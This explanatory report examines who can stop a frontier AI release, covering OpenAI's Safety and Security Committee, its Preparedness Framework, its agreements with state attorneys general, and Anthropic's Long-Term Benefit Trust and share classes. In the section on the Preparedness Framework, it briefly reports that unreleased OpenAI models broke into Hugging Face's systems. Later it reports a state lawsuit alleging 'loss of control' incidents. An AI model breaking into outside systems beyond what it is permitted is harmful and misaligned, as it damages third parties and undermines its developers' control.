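# Who can stop a frontier AI release: telling advisory bodies from oversight bodies

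## What governance bodies are and what powers they can hold

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and somebody decides whether the results are acceptable. Several developers give one or more standing groups a defined role in that decision. Such a group is a governance body, whether it belongs to the board of directors, management or neither.

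Companies often describe these groups' work as oversight, which means that someone supervises the decision-makers and can change the outcome. An advisory body is weaker because the decision-maker may lawfully ignore its recommendation. Published documents do not always make clear which kind a company has. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety rules of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and could not tell whether the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" in Google DeepMind's rules advise or oversee. A body's powers depend first on company law.

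### The board and its duties

Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. In practice, directors meet periodically and leave daily work to officers, headed by a chief executive. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires senior executives. It acts by majority vote unless the company's own rules require more. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them. A chief executive who releases a model therefore acts on authority from the board, which the board can withdraw.

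Each director owes the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, a State of Delaware guide, describes the duty of care as a duty to make informed decisions. Directors must study the material information and read critically what management gives them. Courts generally step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put personal gain ahead of the company. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has systems for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. Directors who fail to make that effort can face personal liability.

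Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule when directors have no conflict of interest and act carefully and in good faith. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess a decision, even if it turns out badly, so a board has wide freedom to release a model or hold it back. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen experts. A board that follows its safety experts is therefore better protected if a shareholder later sues, but the section does not require it to follow them.

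### Public benefit corporations

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must seek to maximise long-term value for shareholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

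A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations on 29 July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A committee of independent directors at MPower Financing, which was short of cash, had approved a financing that would raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, citing an older rule that directors who sell control of a company must get the best price for its shareholders. The court held that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance all three interests. It then dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

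The same protection should cover a board whether it gives up revenue by holding back a dangerous model or releases the model after hearing and weighing the warnings. This is an inference, since the case was about a financing and the plaintiffs never challenged how the committee balanced the three interests. Enforcement is also narrow, so the legal form permits caution but does little to compel it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company, or in a listed company the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares, can sue over the balancing duty. A member of the public harmed by a model has no claim under it.

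A company can accept a stricter rule. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions.

### Committees, trusts and councils

A board committee consists only of directors. Under section 141(c)(2), the board may give it any or all of the board's own powers, except that a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters (other than the election or removal of directors) that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. Neither exception covers releasing an AI model, so a board may delegate that decision completely. It may also give a committee almost no power. When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee, the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members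 included the chief executive, Sam Altman. A board resolution or bylaw defines each committee's powers. The board can ordinarily revoke by resolution any power it granted by resolution, unless another document prevents it.

A management committee consists of officers and employees, and it gets its authority from the executives it may need to challenge. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal leaders. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, is also a management committee, despite its name. Stelling and colleagues describe its members as three managers of risk and responsible AI and the general counsel.

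A trust is separate from the company, and its trustees hold property or legal rights for the purpose stated in its founding document. Section 141(d) allows a company's founding certificate, or charter, to give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. A trust that holds such shares can elect directors without having a seat on the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known example among frontier developers.

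An expert council has no standing under the corporate statute. A company creates one by invitation or contract and can usually end it just as easily. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) mentions Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. It also mentions police equipment maker Axon's ethics board, which in effect stopped operating in June 2022 after three years.

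### Powers over a release

The weakest power a governance body can hold is the right to be informed. Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's safety rules, since replaced, under which the board and the Trust received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Receiving reports changes nothing by itself, but a body can hardly use any greater power well without them.

The next power is the right to give advice, which can be detailed and demanding. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what the Safety Advisory Group may recommend, from approving a deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, but leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership.

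A body has slightly more power if it can demand a written answer. Executives may still overrule it, but they have to give their reasons, which leaves a record to consult if something goes wrong. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such a record for every consequential decision, showing who raised a challenge beforehand and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. They concede that a record does little good if it can't change anything. (Three of the four authors work on tools for such reviews.)

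A body with the power to delay can hold a release for a fixed period, after which the decision returns to whoever held it before. Even a few weeks may matter if testers need the time. A power to require changes goes further, since the release can then proceed only on the body's terms. Those requirements may match the advice that the Safety Advisory Group gives, but management has to comply with them.

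The strongest power a body can hold is an approval right, a rule that an action may not go ahead until that body consents, so a release stays blocked if the body does nothing. A power to reverse decisions, which OpenAI's framework gives to the board "where necessary", is weaker because the release goes ahead unless the board acts, and a busy or badly informed board will often do nothing. Both count as blocking power, the authority to halt or delay an action that would otherwise go ahead. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that OpenAI's restructuring deal would let the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of models.

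This order ranks formal authority, which may not match influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of bank supervisors, who first ask a question, then issue a warning and finally give an order, using the milder steps a thousand times for each use of the harshest. A bank heeds the warning because it knows an order can follow. A body that can only warn can't follow up with an order, although executives may still listen out of respect or fear of embarrassment.

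Appointment power is the authority to choose or remove the directors who supervise management. It falls outside this order because it acts on people rather than on the release itself. OpenAI's nonprofit has the exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. Whoever holds this power can influence every decision the company makes, including ones that no rule foresaw, but the power works slowly. To stop a launch due on Friday, the holder would first have to learn of it, and may have no right to be told. It would then have to replace enough directors to form a majority and rely on the new directors to vote against the launch.

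### The decisions at stake

Public release gets the most attention, but Rosenbacke and colleagues call it the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which make release hard to avoid. Five of these decisions matter most.

The earliest decision a governance body can have power over is whether to start or continue a training run. Some dangers arise before anyone outside the company has access to a model, so OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability.

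Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, often before public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A governance body whose remit begins at public release would not oversee this use.

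Public release is hard to undo, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy. To get a model withdrawn once it is in use, a body needs the power to order the developer to withdraw it, because the power to refuse consent only helps before release.

The last decision is whether to change the safety framework, the developer's published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding on training and release. These rules often determine when a governance body gets involved, and companies sometimes rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it published a long explanation.

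An invented company, Halden AI, shows how a body's power can vary from one decision to the next. Halden's board sets up a safety committee of three directors and gives it these powers over any model above a capability threshold in the company's framework:

| Decision | Committee's power | If the committee objects |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Receives a monthly report | Chief executive decides |
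| Internal deployment | Advises | Chief executive decides |
| Public release | Must consent | No release |
| Withdrawal | Can suspend the model for 14 days | Full board then decides |
| Change to the framework | Advises | Full board decides |

In March the committee blocks Halden from releasing a new model because testers cannot rule out that it would help an amateur attack a power grid. The chief executive then decides to use the model inside the company to write code for its successor. The committee objects in writing, and she reads the objection and goes ahead. This breaks no rule, because the committee has blocking power over the public release but is only an advisory body on internal use. In June the board raises the capability threshold, again over the committee's objection, so the model no longer needs the committee's consent to go on sale.

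### Five views of oversight

People who accept these legal facts can still disagree about which arrangement amounts to real oversight. Some hold that a body oversees a release only if it can stop it. Others look to whoever can choose and dismiss the directors, since the directors control everything else. Some people in risk management and auditing emphasize assurance, an independent check, reported to the board, that risk controls exist and work. Their best-known scheme, the Three Lines model, separates the people who own a risk from those who challenge them and from the internal auditors who check both. Defenders of expert councils reply that informed advice from people with no stake in the launch can change a decision, even if they have no power to command. Still others believe that no body a company creates for itself can be enough, and that lasting oversight has to come from law and from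 outsiders whom the company can neither pay nor dismiss.

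## Power to stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The simplest of these views is that a governance body oversees a release only if the release cannot go ahead when the body refuses. The argument for it is that the body's powers make no difference when the body and the chief executive agree about whether a model is safe. They matter when the executive wants to launch and the body objects, which is the situation the body exists for. A body that can only advise loses every such dispute unless it changes the executive's mind.

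Executives also have reasons to favor launching. If they delay a release, the company loses revenue immediately and may lose its lead over a competitor, and the chief executive has to explain this to investors and staff. The harm from a dangerous release may never happen, and if it does, most of it falls on people outside the company. Even an honest executive can therefore underrate the danger without noticing. Advice does little to correct this, because the same executive decides how much weight to give it.

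The power to block a release has effects even when nobody uses it. Staff who need a committee's agreement have a reason to finish the tests and hand over the results early, because a gap in the evidence could delay the launch. An adviser depends on their goodwill to get the same results. It also matters that the committee can act before the release, since dismissing the executive afterwards may prevent the next mistake but does not undo the first.

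A committee with the power to block a release may still be too badly informed, too busy or too friendly with management to use it. Members may also hesitate because refusal is so drastic, whereas an adviser can object freely. People who hold that oversight requires blocking power can accept this, since they don't claim that blocking power is enough. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is their fullest example, because it began as an advisory body and public documents record how it gained the power to stop a release.

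### From recommendations to blocking power

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 with four directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI added five of its own technical leaders, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so the committee would be reviewing some work that its own members managed. It had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. The committee could recommend holding back a model it thought too dangerous, but it could not stop the release.

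In September 2024 the board adopted the committee's recommendations, which included independent governance for safety. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman had left the committee, and the published list no longer included any employees. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee would have the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release over safety concerns. This is power to block a release, but the wording does not make clear whether the four members could use it without the rest of the board's agreement.

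The next change came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. OpenAI had planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and Bonta pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control. Both are legally responsible for protecting charities, so OpenAI had good reason to want their agreement before it went ahead. They used that position to obtain commitments about the committee. California's are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Jennings announced a separate Statement of No Objection the next day, and her summary of it includes the same power to halt releases.

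### What the California memorandum gives the committee

Four paragraphs of the memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit define the committee's position.

Under paragraph 8, the charter of the new public benefit corporation, which runs the business, must require its directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests or any other interest, so a quarter's revenue is not a proper reason to vote for a launch. This rule replaces the three-way balancing that Delaware law normally requires of such directors, and it also applies to the committee members' decisions.

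The mission is more open to interpretation. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that an early release serves this mission, for instance because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead.

Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the corporation. It keeps the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent of 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's independence. The memorandum includes only a fragment of that consent, which mentions "overseeing and reviewing" the company's safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, but not approving anything. A committee of the nonprofit's board would also have no automatic authority over the corporation, which has its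 own board. To address both problems, paragraph 9 requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. Paragraph 10 lets him attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees as an observer, and entitles him to whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any further material they get about safety and security. He should therefore learn of a planned launch when the directors do, but he would not learn this way of a test result that management never takes to the board.

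Paragraph 11 states the committee's blocking power most plainly. The committee can demand "mitigation measures", including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Without that last provision, management could answer any objection by saying the model had passed its tests.

This matters because OpenAI's thresholds cover only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI designed them around harms as large as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that worsens its users' mental illness could stay below all of them. Kolter counted such effects among the committee's concerns in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

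The level of protection that the thresholds require can also change. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its own, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A launch could then become permissible even though the model was no safer, but the committee could still refuse it.

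### A release under the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, sets out the launch procedure. Its second version dates from 15 April 2025, before the restructuring. In July 2026 it emerged that unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework.

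OpenAI had apparently not finished rewriting the framework when it classified Astra. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed the model at the Critical level and linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. On 29 September, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quoted the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to new safeguards for training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes further safety reviews during training, internal use and release, but it covers current practice and is not a new edition of the framework. The April 2025 text therefore appears to be the latest published version as of early December 2026.

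Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that may be good at breaking into computer systems. Under OpenAI's framework, staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of internal leaders. The group considers the scores when deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, but it isn't bound by them. It can also ask for deeper research, such as attacks by expert testers or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

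If the model reaches the High level, meaning it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, it needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff describe these in a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each possibility, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. For a model with hacking skills, the protections might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and limiting access to trusted customers.

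The Safety Advisory Group then recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The framework directs the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person accepts or rejects the remaining risk and decides whether to launch. Leadership can decide before the group has finished its work, since the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The group settles some preliminary questions, such as whether the framework covers a model in a doubtful case,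 but it is only an advisory body on the release itself.

The Safety and Security Committee becomes involved only at this point. It gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course "where necessary". The text does not require the launch to wait for the committee, and the power to reverse a decision belongs to the full board. OpenAI's later commitments in the memorandum are much stronger because they let the committee itself halt a release, but the release procedure does not yet reflect them.

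### Consent before a launch or power to stop one

The memorandum doesn't make clear whether each release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee stops it. The "effective approval right" in paragraph 9 suggests that consent is required, but paragraph 11 lets the committee require a halt, which suggests that releases go ahead by default.

The difference would matter most when the committee is divided, late or uninformed. The comparison below assumes that the committee has four members, as O'Brien reported in November 2025, and decides by majority vote.

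| Situation | If the committee must consent | If the committee must act to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Two members favour the release and two oppose it | No release | Release |
| The test results arrive on the eve of the launch and the members cannot meet | The launch waits | The launch goes ahead |
| The committee asks for more data | The launch waits for the data | The launch goes ahead unless the committee also orders a halt |
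| Management does not tell the committee about a release | Management breaks the rule | The committee has nothing to act on |

A consent rule requires management to persuade the committee that a model is safe enough, whereas a committee with the power to halt a release has to find the problem, agree that it is serious and act before the launch. This is hard for part-time directors when the company's staff control the evidence and the timetable.

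A consent rule also has a drawback. OpenAI releases models often, and if every minor update needed a vote, the committee might start approving papers that nobody had read. A sensible arrangement could require the committee's consent for major releases and let it halt the rest. The public documents are compatible with this arrangement but do not establish that OpenAI has it.

Some evidence suggests that releases need the committee's consent. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security, an odd description of a body that intervenes only occasionally. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he added that it had caused other delays by asking for more data "prior to final review". If launches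 regularly wait for the committee's final review, they need its consent in practice, whatever the contract provides.

The other reading has at least as much support in the documents. The word "effective" may mean that the committee's power works like an approval right but is not formally one. The California Attorney General also accepted that the right would be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. The fullest published account of that practice is the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides and the committee can review. On this reading, the contract may have added little. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had, and he described one of those powers as the ability to "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions. A committee with an approval right could withhold its consent, so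 it would not need to request a delay.

OpenAI's November 2026 account leaves unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. OpenAI writes that its safety determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee. "May be" does not make either step compulsory, and "overseen" could mean a vote before each launch or a briefing after it.

The safest conclusion is that the committee can block a release, but that its approval right remains unproven. Blocking power is enough to meet the simple definition of oversight, because OpenAI cannot lawfully go ahead with a release the committee has refused. But OpenAI may be able to go ahead if the committee says nothing, which many people would not expect from the phrase "approval right".

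### Who can enforce or weaken these powers

The memorandum is an agreement between California's Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit. Either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no expiry date, and a party can end it only with the other's written consent. It sets no penalties, so a court that found a breach would have to decide the remedy. The terms apply only to the parties, so an employee or user who noticed a breach could report it but probably could not sue over it.

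Enforcement inside the company is more awkward. The approval right is in a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation, so the nonprofit would be the natural party to enforce it if the corporation launched a model over the committee's refusal. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and they would be deciding whether to act against a company they direct. The nonprofit could instead replace the corporation's directors, though that would probably take longer than the launch.

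Public officials are therefore the more credible enforcers. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Two states can hold the company to similar commitments, though their willingness may depend on who is in office and how much those officials know.

Bonta sued OpenAI on California's behalf in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit makes the threat of enforcement more believable, but a state can sue over unsafe conduct on many grounds, so the case does not by itself show that a court would uphold the committee's powers.

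OpenAI can also weaken the committee without openly breaking the memorandum. The nonprofit's board created the committee's authority by written consent and could ordinarily change it the same way. Paragraph 11 guards against the most drastic change by committing OpenAI to the committee's continued authority to halt releases. For other "material changes", the nonprofit need only give the Attorney General "advance notice". The memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not require the Attorney General's consent.

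The nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to certain other changes: a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a reduction in its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either company's headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the material facts, and the Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review it. Changes to the committee's authority are not on this list, so OpenAI may have to give only a day's warning before narrowing the committee's remit. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General any material amendments to the contract that contains the approval right, but only "promptly", which may mean after they take effect.

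The rules that trigger the committee's involvement can also change. In September 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework for model launches that the committee would approve. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Material updates to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, are to be "presented to" the committee. If the new Preparedness Framework follows the current procedure, the chief executive will have the final say on rules that help determine what the committee sees. The committee could object, and it might be able to use its approval right if the contract covers such a change.

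### OpenAI's account and the coalition's criticism

OpenAI and the committee's chair say the committee has real authority and a broad remit. Kolter told O'Brien that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons to the effects of chatbots on ordinary users. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential, but he later testified that it had used its power to delay and had met no pushback. OpenAI says that it now paces its work to meet its safety standards and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence of caution at the company, but it does not show that anyone else could have forced OpenAI to hold the model back.

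The coalition Not For Private Gain accepts part of this account in its September 2026 report, by lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The report rates OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It rates the company only "presumed compliant" on the approval right, because OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it remains in force. The coalition calls on OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and the board's written consent of September 2024. It also wants the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

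The most important question is what "safety and security" means, because the phrase limits both the approval right and the rule that only the mission may be considered. OpenAI has not published a definition. The excerpt of the board's consent in the memorandum covers both "development and deployment", so the approval right may extend to training runs and internal use. The halting power in paragraph 11 names only releases, although a broad reading of "mitigation measures" could cover more than releases.

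Astra shows why the definition matters. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The coalition objects that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The coalition also considers the new safeguards improvised.

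OpenAI would presumably argue that it paused some work on Astra and set out stronger protections before the release, even if it did so outside the framework. The framework's text partly supports this, since it requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but does not state where. But an update was clearly expected, and OpenAI did not provide one. If "safety and security" includes the development of dangerous models, the committee had a say over restarting that run. If it includes only releases, management could restart the run on its own authority and bring the committee a finished model.

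The coalition has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and some of its complaints rest on inference about what happened inside the company. But anyone can check its complaint about secrecy by comparing the memorandum with the framework, because the documents that would settle the committee's powers are not public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the report's signatories, was "cautiously optimistic" when he spoke to O'Brien shortly after the memorandum. He thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" or could remain words on paper. The two formal delays are some evidence that the commitments are more than words, but only the contract can establish whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent before its next launch.

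## Power to choose the directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Which releases OpenAI's committee can stop depends on wording, such as the meaning of "safety and security", and OpenAI's directors can change some of that wording. A board can rewrite the safety framework, narrow a committee's remit or dismiss the chief executive, so some people conclude that whoever chooses the directors has lasting control.

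The power to choose directors influences releases mostly through anticipation. A chief executive who knows the directors can dismiss her will consider what they would accept before she proposes a launch, and directors who can lose their seats will think the same way about whoever appointed them. Shareholders control ordinary companies in the same way. They almost never vote on a product, but executives pay close attention to what they want.

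Choosing directors is also easier for outsiders than judging models. A committee needs test results, specialist knowledge and time to decide whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and it needs them again for the next model. Trustees choosing directors have to judge whether a candidate understands the technology and would accept losing revenue for the sake of safety. Anthropic makes a related case in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing that it wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against public benefit at "key junctures".

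*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes similar arrangements at two other companies. The Hershey Trust appoints every director of the American chocolate maker, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors at the Danish drug company. Hershey's profits pay for a school and Novo Nordisk's pay for medical research, so both bodies need their company to make money and have little reason to quarrel with investors. Trustees who might ask a company to give up revenue for safety have a harder job, and neither example shows that they would succeed.

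### Objections to relying on appointments

The main objection is that appointment power is too slow and indirect to settle a dispute over a particular release. Trustees cannot tell directors how to vote, because under Delaware law a director owes her duties to the company and all its shareholders, even if only one class of shareholders elected her.

The power is also poorly suited to small disputes. Suppose the trustees believe a model needs two more weeks of testing. Removing directors over two weeks would alarm staff and investors and deprive the board of people who know the company, so sensible trustees probably wouldn't do it. Executives can predict this, so although the threat of removal may restrain a reckless chief executive, it has much less influence on the ordinary decisions about testing and timing before every launch.

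Fried and Reiter also argue that people who guard a company's mission may do too much, since they answer to nobody. Critics usually expect the opposite failure, that they will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

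Fried and Reiter have little evidence for a general rule. They draw on two failures, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss. The Ben & Jerry's directors also made the disputed decision themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees can only choose the people who make such decisions. But the Ben & Jerry's example helps explain why investors would want a way to override such a body.

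### The trustees and the share classes

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first choose one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of managing property for named beneficiaries. Beneficiaries can normally sue trustees who neglect their duties, but a purpose trust has none, so enforcement depends on whoever its terms allow to sue.

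The trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company explained when it announced the appointments of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Consultation gives Anthropic's managers a chance to object to a candidate but no formal veto. Anthropic also said in the Cuéllar announcement that trustees have no financial stake in the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

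The founders had more influence at the start because they helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says their involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

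Anthropic described its current structure when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It sent regulators a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). A third amendment followed on 17 November, two days before the shares began trading. The structure uses five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) summarises as follows:

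| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
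| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds the single Class F share. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority decides (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Four of the seven founders can therefore decide a general shareholder vote over public investors' objections. The founders keep their 50.1% of voting rights even if Anthropic issues more shares or they sell their own, since their votes don't depend on their economic stake (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

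The Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options and other rights. At the $70 to $78 a share estimated in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each stake would be worth roughly $17 billion to $19 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which weakens but does not remove their personal interest in a higher share price. The trustees have no such interest, which is the main reason to give them a power that the founders lack.

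Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so its nominating committee does not have to consist of independent directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust still chooses the Class T directors, but a senior manager now has a formal role in the board's work on nominations.

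### Who can override the trust

People have doubted the trust's independence for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter described this power as a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders remove the trustees. Anthropic called it a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter noted that its full terms were still not public, and thought it protected investors but made the trustees less able to pursue their mission.

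The founders' new Class F share changes who could use such an override. Suppose it needed two-thirds of all general votes, with the Class F share counted in the total. Outside investors have at most 49.9%, so they could never reach that threshold alone. The founders would start with 50.1% and need only about a third of the remaining votes, some of which they already hold through their Class A shares. The Class F share would therefore protect the trust from investors who wanted faster releases but leave it more exposed to the founders.

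Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reached a similar conclusion from the October prospectus. He believes the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. He explains that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that this class expires when the founders' share does.

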